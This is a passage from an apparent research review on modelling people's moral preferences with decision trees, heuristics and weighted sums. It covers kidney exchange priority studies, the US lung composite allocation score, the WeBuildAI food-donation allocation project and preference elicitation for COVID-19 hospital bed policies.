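This method requires agreement because no consistent principle can fit two opposite verdicts on the same case, whereas a tree can leave a group of answers divided. Anderson and Anderson therefore want to use only cases where ethicists agree about both the relevant features and the right action. They expect such cases to be common where autonomous machines are likely to work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. In one test, ethicists agreed with the system's judgment on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent. That result is encouraging for areas where ethicists already agree, but it provides little evidence about kidney allocation, where respondents disagree even about which features should count.

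Some models also apply past cases directly to new ones, without deriving a general principle. *Comparing Case-based Classification Models with Interpretable Machine Learning Classification Models* (Bogaards, 2023), a master's thesis, compares the two kinds of model on moral judgments about kidney allocation. In the case-based approach, an earlier decision settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the winner. If a patient with two dependents won a comparison, an otherwise identical patient with three must also win against the same rival. If the patient with three dependents would gain fewer years of life than the earlier winner, the earlier decision doesn't settle the case. This rule avoids unsupported guesses but leaves many cases undecided.

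### Simple rules as a theory of how people decide

Trees and lists are convenient formats for a computer, and some psychologists claim that people also decide by short sequences of tests. On this view, a person uses a heuristic, a decision strategy that ignores part of the information. One such strategy is a fast-and-frugal tree, in which every test can lead immediately to a decision. Another is a lexicographic rule, which compares two options on the most important feature and moves on to the next feature only if they are tied.

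The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has applied this idea to morality, arguing in *Moral Intuition* (2023) that the heuristics behind moral intuitions are the same ones people use for other social problems. In an earlier article (2010), he holds that moral behaviour depends on how well these heuristics match a person's surroundings as well as on the mind that uses them. If so, a tree learned from an online survey might not describe how the same respondent would decide in a hospital. In *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008), he uses heuristics to explain what people do and denies that they are "normative ideals".

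Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested two models of real bail decisions made in two courts. One weighed and combined all the relevant information, as due process would require. The other, the Matching Heuristic, checked a few facts in a fixed order. If one pointed to a punitive decision, such as refusing bail, it stopped and predicted that decision. Otherwise, it predicted a lenient one. The heuristic predicted better in both courts. The judges were relying on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which Dhami calls "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, which is a reason to distrust the judges' decisions.

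The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair because the heuristic could use whichever number of facts gave the best results, while the weighing model had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) addressed this objection in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, a study of 639 cases decided by two traffic judges in Israel. They classed a sentence as punitive if it was more severe than the median. They fitted both kinds of model to a random half of the cases, predicted the other half, and repeated this 50 times. They also tested a version of the weighing model in which the number of variables could vary.

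They didn't reproduce Dhami's result. The best version of the weighing model predicted slightly better than the best version of the heuristic, but the difference wasn't significant. The heuristic used fewer than two variables on average, while the weighing model used between six and nine when it didn't have to include them all. The heuristic is therefore a simpler summary of the judges' sentencing decisions, but this doesn't show that the judges looked at only two facts, and neither judge agreed to discuss how they decided.

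The result also depended on whether the heuristic used counts or proportions. Leiser and Schatzberg give the example of 400 men, of whom 300 received a severe sentence, and 100 women, of whom 90 did. Dhami's version of the heuristic would treat being a man as the sign of a severe sentence, because more men received one. An alternative version would treat being a woman as the sign, because a larger proportion of women did. Switching from counts to proportions raised the heuristic's average accuracy from 57 to 61 percent. When the heuristic used counts, a weighing model with well-chosen weights did significantly better.

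These scores are poor, since guessing would be right about half the time. The measure of severity may partly explain them, because Leiser and Schatzberg could not know how the judges traded off fines, licence suspensions and prison terms, and counted all three equally.

One judge's sentences showed a clear interaction between ethnicity and failure to appear in court. The judge gave punitive sentences to 89 percent of Arab defendants who failed to appear. For Arab defendants who appeared, and for Jewish defendants whether they appeared or not, the figure was between 45 and 49 percent. A model that adds separate effects for ethnicity and absence would attribute part of this pattern to each, although neither made much difference without the other. A rule about absent Arab defendants describes the pattern directly and makes it easy to notice. The cases may have differed in other ways, though,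 so the figures don't prove that the judge treated ethnicity as a reason.

In *Predicting moral judgments of corporate responsibility with formal decision heuristics* (2009), Coenen and Marewski asked people which of two companies had dealt more fairly with the consequences of the financial crisis. They compared three ways of predicting the answers: a weighted sum of features, a sum with equal weights, and a lexicographic rule. All three predicted better than chance for a majority of the participants. This supports the use of formal models for moral judgments, but it gives no reason to prefer the lexicographic rule to the sums.

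Sunstein (2008), in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, replies to Gigerenzer that moral heuristics exist and sometimes lead people into moral error. This would be a reason to correct a model of someone's heuristics before letting it allocate anything. But a heuristic is a shortcut to some further goal, and Fried, in *moral heuristics and the means/end distinction*, asks how anyone can tell whether a moral intuition is a shortcut or a principle in its own right. A respondent who always prefers patients with dependents may be making a quick estimate of which death would cause more suffering, and should then welcome a correction when the estimate is wrong. Or the respondent may think these patients have a stronger claim whatever the total suffering, and then the same correction would replace their view with someone else's. The respondent's choices alone may not show which explanation is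 right, and a tree fitted to those choices would look the same in both cases.

### When weights and priorities give the same answers

A weighted sum can sometimes reproduce a strict order of priority exactly, which makes near-ties between the models less surprising. Suppose a respondent choosing between patients A and B considers three yes-or-no features in strict order, first whether each patient is urgent, then whether they have dependents, and then whether they have waited more than five years. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice in every pair. If only A is urgent, A leads by 4 points on urgency, and B can recover at most 2 + 1 = 3. If the patients are equally urgent, a lead of 2 on dependents outweighs the 1 for waiting. Any weights will work as long as each is larger than all the lower ones combined, so 100, 10 and 1 would also work.

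In a survey with only such features, the choices can't show whether the respondent adds up points or stops at the first difference, though their consistency might provide a clue. When A is urgent but B is ahead on both other features, A leads by 1 point, and the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen. When A is ahead on all three, it leads by 7 points and the chance is 99.9 percent. Someone who stops at urgency has no reason to be less reliable in the first case. But multiplying all three weights by ten would bring both chances close to 100 percent, so consistency is a useful clue only if the respondent makes some mistakes.

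The same method works for numerical features if their range is limited. The tree in the original kidney example puts patients with dependents ahead of those without, and then compares life-years. If no two patients can differ by more than 40 life-years, and each year is worth 0.2 points, then life-years can make a difference of at most 8 points. A weight of 9 on "has any dependents" therefore preserves the priority.

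Weights cannot reproduce a strict ranking of features if a lower-ranked feature has no upper limit. Whatever the weight on dependents, a large enough gap in life-years will outweigh it. With 9 points for dependents and 0.2 for each year of life, a 45-year gap offsets the 9 points, and any larger gap reverses the choice. Raising the 9 to 9,000 only moves that point to 45,000 years. Setting the weight on life-years to zero would prevent the reversal, but then life-years could no longer decide between two patients who both have dependents. Human lifespans are short enough that a large weight on dependents avoids the problem, but it could matter in practice for a feature such as money or the number of people affected.

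The weights also fail if the top-ranked feature can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose waiting time takes strict priority over life-years. A patient who has waited one second longer must then be chosen over one who would gain 40 more years of life, and so must a patient who has waited a thousandth of a second longer. No finite weight on waiting time is large enough for every such difference. Few people would defend this priority once they saw its implications. More plausibly, a respondent would ignore small differences in waiting time. Half of the twenty people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other nonlinear treatments of a feature. But thresholds on differences can produce cycles like the one among X, Y and Z, which no set of weights can reproduce.

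Trees have the opposite weakness, in that they represent steady trade-offs poorly. Under the original weights, leads of one, two and three dependents are worth 4, 8 and 12 years of life. A tree that tests one difference at a time needs a separate branch for each cutoff. If waiting time also counts, each year's difference in waiting moves every cutoff by half a year, and the tree needs another set of branches for each of those differences. A tree small enough for a committee to read has to replace most of these cutoffs with a few rough ones, even for a respondent who trades off the features at constant rates.

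## How have such models been used to decide who gets an organ?

In the kidney examples so far, two patients compete for one organ, but a kidney exchange has to choose between whole sets of transplants. Suppose a husband wants to give his wife a kidney but their blood types are incompatible, and a sister who wants to help her brother has the same problem. If the husband's kidney suits the brother and the sister's suits the wife, the two pairs can swap donors. Three or four pairs can also form a ring in which each donor gives to the next pair's patient. Exchanges keep the rings short because all the operations have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

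The obvious goal for the matching software is to arrange as many transplants as possible, but different sets of swaps can tie for the most transplants. Suppose a patient with blood type A has a donor with type B, and two patients with type B each have a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Either way, two patients get a kidney and one of the type B patients doesn't. If the software only counts transplants, which type B patient gets the kidney depends on incidental details of its search method.

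### Scores for eight kinds of patient

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, proposed breaking such ties with moral preferences learned from the public. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and discarded characteristics that official policy already used, such as medical compatibility. The team kept the top three categories: age (80 people for counting it, 10 against), health behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 for, 5 against), and general health (44 for, 9 against). Dependents came fourth (18 for, 5 against).

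These numbers partly reflect what came to respondents' minds. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its total. Only 9 people said criminal records ought to count, but Freedman and colleagues point out that 30 might have agreed if asked directly.

For the next survey, the researchers reduced each category to two alternatives. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight possible profiles and 28 pairs of profiles. A new group of 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 choices. Freedman and colleagues pooled the choices and fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each profile:

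| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 1.0000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.2363 |
| 30 | 5 a day | none | 0.1032 |
| 70 | 1 a month | none | 0.0700 |
| 30 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.0357 |
| 70 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.0241 |
| 70 | 5 a day | none | 0.0113 |
| 70 | 5 a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.0028 |

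The model has a slightly different form here. The probability of choosing one profile over another is the first one's score divided by the sum of the two scores, so the top profile should beat the second 1 / 1.2363, or 81 percent, of the time. Each score is e raised to the power of a score of the earlier kind, so the ratio of two scores here corresponds to the difference between two of the earlier scores.

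Scoring each whole profile separately can capture interactions between features. If each feature had a single weight instead, skin cancer would divide every patient's score by the same number. In the table, it divides a young light drinker's score by about 4 and a young heavy drinker's by about 3, but among 70-year-olds it divides a light drinker's score by about 3 and a heavy drinker's by about 4. Some of this variation may be due to chance or to pooling people who disagree.

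Scoring each patient profile separately leaves a 50-year-old without a score, because no respondent saw a patient of that age. Ten features with two values each would produce 1,024 profiles and more than half a million pairs, while a linear model would need only ten weights. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version with feature weights, but they used the profile scores in their simulations.

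### From scores to transplants

Freedman and colleagues' software runs the matching twice. The first run ignores the patients' profiles and finds the largest possible number of transplants. The second run considers only sets of swaps that achieve this number, and picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. The scores therefore never reduce the number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues chose this rule because their respondents had compared single patients, not different numbers of patients. The rule also prevents the overall level of the scores, which pairwise choices don't determine, from affecting the result.

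The spacing of the scores can still matter. Suppose one set of swaps would save a patient with the top profile and one with the bottom profile, and another would save two 30-year-old light drinkers with skin cancer in remission. With the scores in the table, the first set has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.473. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced scores, from 1 down to 0.993, that kept the profiles in the same order. With those, the second set has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. In their simulations, though, changing the spacing made very little difference to who got a kidney. This is reassuring, because a score four times as high doesn't mean that saving the patient is four times as important.

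The main simulation covered five years of daily matching, repeated 20 times, and assumed that half of the planned transplants would fall through. About 62 percent of pairs found a match whether or not the software used the scores. Match rates were about the same for every profile when the software ignored the scores, but when it used them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Using the scores raised match rates for the top three profiles and lowered them for the bottom three.

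Nearly all of this effect fell on pairs in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. These pairs have few possible matches, because type O patients can only take kidneys from type O donors and AB kidneys suit only AB patients. Other pairs found matches at roughly the same rate under both algorithms. The public's low ranking of 70-year-old heavy drinkers would therefore make little difference to one who is easy to match, but one with type O blood might lose the transplant. Freedman and colleagues don't say whether this counts for or against setting such priorities.

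### A new set of preferences for each donor

With fixed scores, the top profile wins every simple tie against the second, even though some respondents preferred the second. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, reused the survey answers but preserved some of this disagreement. Her model returns to feature weights and assumes that people's weights on youth, light drinking and the absence of cancer follow a bell-shaped distribution. It estimates the averages, the spread and the correlations between the weights.

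Each time a new pair enters the simulated exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's donated kidney. The weights represent the surveyed population's views, not the donor's. As before, the software considers only matchings with the maximum number of transplants.

Freedman evaluated the results by the rank of each recipient's profile among the eight, from 1 (first) to 8 (last), under the weights drawn for the donor. Over 50 simulations of five years each, the median of the average ranks was 3.24 with sampled weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three methods matched about 62 percent of patients.

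Sampling improved on fixed scores by less than half a place in rank. The measure is also biased towards sampling, because the same weights guide the matching and define the rank. The result confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but Freedman didn't ask any respondents whether they preferred the outcome.

Sampling also makes the priorities less harsh. Each profile's chances fell between those under fixed scores and those under no priorities, because the software occasionally draws weights that favour an unpopular profile. But two patients with the same profile can fare differently because of a random draw, as in a weighted lottery. A patient who loses might reasonably ask why the spread of opinion in a survey should decide the outcome.

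Both studies went no further than simulation, and neither reports that any exchange adopted its method. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using its weights for real patients. In The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, their co-author John Dickerson said he didn't think any of the team wanted to crowdsource organ allocation fully. An expert committee decides the weights for the United States national pilot exchange whose software he had helped write. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, later trained models on kidney surveys that included dependents and criminal records, also only for research.

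### The official score for lungs

Official bodies use weighted sums to allocate organs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the allocation rules in the United States, and its composite allocation score for lungs came into use on 9 March 2023 (Lung Transplant Foundation, *Transplant Talk*, 2023). The patient with the highest score for a particular pair of lungs has the highest priority. OPTN (2021) explains that lungs were the first organ to move to this system partly because the existing rules had formulas for survival with and without a transplant.

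To set the weights, staff at UNOS, the non-profit that worked on the new system, first used thousands of past rankings to infer what weights the old policy implied. According to a presentation from Optum Health Education (2022), closeness to the donor accounted for 81 percent of the score.

The OPTN then used a method called the analytic hierarchy process to ask the transplant community what the priorities should be. From August to October 2020, participants compared attributes directly, such as medical urgency and survival after the transplant, and judged which was more important and by how much. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg avoid such direct questions about weights. The lung committee, made up largely of specialists, reviewed the results and then repeated the exercise itself. OPTN's *Lung Meeting Summary* (2020) says only that the results "can help inform" the weights.

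The committee also requested simulations of several alternatives. Valapour describes an analysis that varied the weights on urgency, survival after transplant and placement efficiency (which favours patients close to the donor). The table compares the committee's own result, from OPTN's *Lung Committee Update* (2021), with the policy weights in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

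| Component | Committee's exercise (%) | Policy from March 2023 (%) | Policy from May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Biological difficulty of finding a donor | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 when registered | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Previous living donor | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 6 | 10 | 15 |

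The comparisons alone did not determine the final weights. Survival after transplant ended up with almost twice the weight that the committee's exercise had given it, and the weight for childhood fell by about a third.

The score is additive, but parts of it are not linear. Under the 2023 weights, each extra year of expected survival in the first five years after a transplant adds 5 points, being under 18 adds 20, and having donated an organ adds 5. Urgency is worth up to 25 points, which follow a steep curve. A patient expected to live for only half of the coming year without a transplant gets about 4 points, and patients get most of the rest only if they are closer to death.

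Under the lung score, patients with type O blood receive 5 points because fewer donors are compatible with them, while AB patients receive none. These points compensate for the same kind of disadvantage that made type O patients so vulnerable to the public's priorities in the simulated kidney exchange.

### Who has the final say

The OPTN's board of directors makes the final decision. In November 2025, it used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent and reduce the other weights in proportion. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had documented a rise in lungs allocated outside the official order. The board hoped that shorter journeys would make the order easier to follow. The change took effect in May 2026 and will expire after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

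The published formulas show that this change was much bigger than the move from 10 to 15 percent suggests, because the board also replaced the scale that converts distance into points. Under the old scale, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital scored about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away, which was equivalent to about three months of expected survival after a transplant. The gap is now 9 points, or almost two years of expected survival.

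The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to the authorities to object that the board had not followed the lung committee's unanimous recommendations. One doctor who commented on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* argued that out-of-order allocation was already falling and that the committee had favoured enforcing the existing rules. Several commenters feared that more patients would die on the waiting list. The board responded that it will monitor the results closely after the change.

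A similar score for kidneys is still not in use. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reported the results of a community comparison exercise, but the project has been on hold since July 2025 (OPTN, *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary*, 2025). According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency ordered the pause until the network had dealt with out-of-order allocation. In January 2026, HRSA was still reviewing draft proposals for doing so.

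### Which features should count?

The lung score leaves out several features that members of the public would count. Most respondents in the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe thought that smoking and alcohol or drug abuse should affect who gets a kidney, even if the patient had stopped by the time of diagnosis. Many also wanted transplant centres to consider dependents, violent crime, or misbehaviour that had caused the disease. The lung score does count age, in two ways, since children get extra points and an adult's age affects the survival estimates.

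The medical case for counting age is that younger patients usually live longer with a new organ. If that is the whole reason, age is redundant once doctors have a good estimate of survival. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest testing whether it is the whole reason by varying age and life expectancy separately in the questions. Freedman and colleagues' survey couldn't test this because it didn't give respondents life expectancies. Someone who chose a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old may have been thinking of the years gained, or may have felt that the older patient had already had a fair share of life.

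Even using age only to predict survival is disputed. In their comment on the lung policy, two directors of a transplant programme in Florida argued that older patients with scarred lungs already score lower because of their shorter predicted survival, even though they benefit substantially from a transplant. The directors expect the new distance rule to make this worse because these patients will lose offers from far away.

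Drinking raises both a medical question and a question of fault. Doctors can assess whether a patient's drinking threatens the new kidney. Holding past drinking against someone also means assuming that it caused the disease, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that nobody can be certain of this in a particular case. It is also hard to decide how much unhealthy behavior should count against a patient. Dickerson asked The Outline whether one hamburger should, or ten hamburgers and four beers. He hopes surveys can help to draw the line in a principled way. Surveys can show where most people would draw it, but a patient who loses priority as a result could fairly ask for a better reason than majority opinion.

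Dependents present a different problem because they have little to do with medicine. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's small children should count. They left dependents out because so few people had mentioned them, although The Outline attributed the decision to disagreement among the respondents. Counting dependents favors patients with children, and many childless people did not choose to be childless. Even people who think dependents should count may not want to give them a fixed weight. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that having five or ten children might count for little or nothing if the patient had been convicted of child abuse.

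The law also restricts what the public can add to an official score, which has to comply with the National Organ Transplant Act and a federal regulation called the OPTN Final Rule. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (Alcorn, 2020) includes an analysis of the lung proposal under both.

A forbidden feature can still influence decisions when it is left out of the model. For example, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that postal codes can bring back race and wealth. They propose comparing the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correcting the model if those chances differ. The same check would make sense for the lung score, which now depends more heavily on where a patient's hospital is.

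Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue for consulting the public mainly because experts' values may differ from those of the community they serve. They add that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and that people who feel ignored may be less inclined to support the hospitals. But they accept that the public is sometimes misinformed, and this could have affected the kidney survey. Freedman and colleagues think that whoever sets real priorities should be able to ask an expert about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, but their survey gave respondents only that phrase. Some respondents may have taken it to mean that the patient would probably die soon. If so, the model includes a medical mistake as if it were a moral preference.

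## How have they been used to allocate food donations and hospital care?

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who ran, supplied or depended on the service being modelled, whereas the people whose preferences shaped the simulated kidney exchanges had no part in running one. The service was 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh that redistributes surplus food. When a shop calls with food that will soon expire, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer who sees the job on an app drives it there.

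On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often chose recipients for convenience. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted software that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and distribute the food more fairly. Fairness can conflict with keeping journeys short, because donors are often in wealthier areas. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but may bypass the people who need it most.

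### Two models for each participant

Lee and colleagues recruited 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and the researchers thought they would know little about how the deliveries work. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead.

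The researchers took the features from earlier interviews about fair allocation. Participants saw the travel time from the donor, the number of clients the organisation serves, and the poverty rate, typical income and access to fresh food in its neighbourhood. They also saw how long ago the organisation had last received a donation, how many it had received in three months, and whether the donated food was a common type, such as bread. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might lead participants to guess the clients' race, age or gender.

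Lee and colleagues then built two models of each participant's views. For the first, the participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated pairwise comparisons, and an algorithm fitted a linear utility model with Gaussian noise, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for driving dilemmas. For the second, 15 participants wrote their own scoring rules. A participant might give an organisation 20 points if the poverty rate in its area is above 30 percent, and 10 more if it has received nothing for a month. Like the linear model, these rules add up a score, but they often contain thresholds. The researchers also tried having people draw decision trees by hand, but the trees quickly became too complicated.

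Participants could change their minds during the study. While writing his rules, one volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. He decided that size shouldn't matter, then answered new comparisons to test whether he could apply this consistently. Thirteen participants answered another 50 to 100 comparisons after writing their rules, and the algorithm learned their weights again. Keswani and colleagues include this study among those that assume stable preferences, and each fitted model does assume them, but the procedure let people form a view first.

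### Which model represents the participant?

To test the models, the researchers asked participants for 50 new comparisons. Among the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted 83 percent of answers on average, and the participants' own rules predicted 78 percent. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while her own rules were right 80 percent of the time.

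The test favoured the learned models because it used the same kind of question they had been trained on. Many participants had also retrained their learned model after writing their rules, so it reflected their latest thinking. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either method is more accurate in general.

Participants then chose whether the learned model or their own rules better represented their beliefs. They saw graphs of both, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every comparison where the models disagreed with each other or with their own answer. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model. Some thought it balanced the features with more nuance, and some preferred its smooth lines to the steps in their own rules. Four of the other five preferred their own rules because those rules weighed the right features and ignored the rest. The learned models sometimes contained weights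 that people rejected, such as a steadily growing advantage for larger organisations.

The fifth was the director of a shelter and food pantry. His learned model predicted 90 percent of his answers and his own rules predicted only 76 percent, but he chose the rules. He didn't trust his answers to the comparisons, and he thought a policy should come from principles instead of case-by-case decisions.

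The two methods could also bring out different values in the same person. When one staff member compared pairs of organisations, she thought about day-to-day problems like travel time. When she wrote rules, she prioritised poverty and income. She finally chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Other participants found the comparisons more emotional because they pictured real organisations. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages more abstract thinking. This is tentative because there were so few participants, but if it is right, the designer's choice of method also influences which values the software will follow.

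The researchers also tried more flexible models. Decision trees overfitted so badly that the researchers had to limit their depth and prune them, and the linear models still did better. Yet several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a single weight on size cannot represent. Adding squared features captured this preference more faithfully but slightly reduced accuracy, probably because the model had to learn more weights from the same few answers. The linear models therefore did better partly because there was little data.

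### A vote among the models

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could receive it, and a Borda vote combines the rankings. In each ranking, the organisation in position k out of m gets m − k points, so with three organisations the first gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. The organisation with the most points across all the rankings wins.

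Suppose five models rank a shelter, a pantry and an after-school club:

| Ranking | Number of models | Points for shelter | Points for pantry | Points for club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter, pantry, club | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Pantry, club, shelter | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Three of the five models rank the shelter first, but the pantry wins because no model ranks it last. The vote counts only the order in which each model ranks the options, so participants with large fitted weights have no extra influence. The result is also the same whether a model's first choice was far ahead of its second or barely ahead.

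Lee and colleagues gave participants unequal votes. All but one of the participants they asked thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, participants assigned 46 percent of the votes to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Even the donors thought donors should have little say, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. With three staff members and six donors, one staff member's model counted for about as much as eight donors' models.

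The software shows the dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring organisations, along with how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher chooses one. Almost all the participants liked this arrangement. A staff member said that a dispatcher might know which organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

By comparing the models, the staff also discovered that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones. Some volunteers' models gave need as much weight as travel time, although the staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access, but she still thought the combined algorithm was fair.

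### Results against the dispatchers' record

Lee and colleagues ran the combined models on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality. It is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
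| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 5 percent of the total when dispatchers allocated the food and about 20 percent when the algorithm did. The algorithm also sent food to somewhat poorer areas with slightly shorter journeys, so the feared conflict between fairness and distance did not appear in this case. The dispatchers' habits had apparently made the allocation less fair and the journeys longer.

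Random allocation produced an even lower Gini index of 32, so much of the gain in equality may come from no longer returning to the same organisations. Unlike random allocation, though, the combined models favoured poorer areas. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or didn't handle the type of food, but it apparently assumed that every other organisation would accept the donation, which dispatchers can't count on. The researchers also didn't compare the combined models with a simple formula written by one member of staff, so the simulation shows that the models can improve on the dispatchers' record, but not how much of the improvement depended on consulting 23 people.

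Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use. In *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, Food Rescue Hero, the non-profit whose software 412 Food Rescue uses, says that a later tool called Suggested Nonprofits grew out of work with Lee and another researcher. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest, favouring those that are close to the donor or haven't received food for a while. It does not yet use neighbourhood data on food insecurity, because the data are missing for some areas. Food Rescue Hero doesn't mention individual models or a vote, so the tool may have kept the features from the research without the participants' weights.

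In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge reports for the same non-profit that the number of rescues going to the quarter of sites that received the fewest has doubled since the tool's launch. That is encouraging, but sites chosen because they received very little often receive more later anyway, and Ridge doesn't compare them with places that didn't use the tool.

### Choosing a policy for hospital beds

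During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals that ran out of critical care beds needed a rule for deciding who would get one. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, asked people to choose between whole rules, called policies. Each of the 25 policies was a small decision tree that gave every patient a score based on age and days spent waiting. Free beds went to the patients with the highest scores. The researchers generated the trees at random and simulated the outcomes of using each one in the United Kingdom between April and July 2020, based on estimates of daily arrivals and of survival at different ages.

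Participants compared the policies by their simulated outcomes. They saw the number of life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the survival rate and the chance of getting a bed. The algorithm also used two measures of inequality between the age groups, which the researchers hid from participants because such measures are hard to interpret. It modeled each participant's view of a policy as a weighted sum of these 16 features. The study thus used decision trees as the policies for ranking patients, and a linear model to rank those policies.

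The algorithm keeps every set of weights that fits the participant's answers so far, rather than a single best estimate, and recommends the policy whose lowest score under any of those weights is highest. Suppose there are only two features, life-years saved and equality between age groups, each scored from 0 to 1, with weights that add up to 1. Policy P scores 1.0 on life-years and 0.2 on equality, R scores 0.2 and 1.0, and Q scores 0.5 on both. Before the participant answers any questions, P and R could each be worth as little as 0.2 to them, while Q is certain to be worth 0.5, so the algorithm would recommend Q.

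It chooses questions in the same cautious way, picking the one that gives the best guarantee after the least helpful answer. If it asks about P and R and the participant prefers P, the weight on life-years must be at least 0.5, and P is worth at least 0.6. If the participant prefers R, R is worth at least 0.6. If it asks about P and Q instead and the participant prefers P, the guarantee stays at 0.5. So it asks about P and R.

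A careless answer could eliminate the participant's true weights, so the algorithm allows for some inconsistency. If the allowance is 0.08, a participant who chose P may value R more by up to 0.08. The weight on life-years can then be as low as 0.45, and P is only certain to be worth at least 0.56. In the real method, all the answers share one total allowance, which grows with the square root of their number. Ten answers get about three times the allowance of one answer, since independent mistakes partly cancel out. Allowing for mistakes also means that each answer rules out fewer possible weights.

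Phebe Vayanos, who also worked on the study, and other colleagues had already found that the method worked well in simulations. To test it on people, Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts and inattentive responses. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the algorithm and ten chosen at random, with three unrelated puzzles in between. Roughly half the participants got the random questions first. Participants could also say they were indifferent. The researchers used the same cautious rule to recommend one policy from each set of answers, then asked each person which of the two policies they preferred.

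Of the 155 people who expressed a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the algorithm's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The researchers call this a 21 percent advantage, meaning that the difference of 33 people is 21 percent of 155, not that the recommended policies were 21 percent better. The other 38 people were indifferent, in some cases because both sets of answers led to the same policy.

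The result is unlikely to be due to chance, and a person's own final choice is a better test than a simulated one. It shows that well-chosen questions helped, but it provides little evidence that people judge policies by a weighted sum, because both recommendations assumed one. Participants also worked quickly, averaging 6.5 minutes for the whole questionnaire, or less than 19 seconds per comparison, although each comparison showed 14 outcomes for two policies. Johnston and colleagues infer that preferences were diverse because 128 people each gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave, but hasty answers would also produce unique sequences.

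### Judging recipients and judging policies

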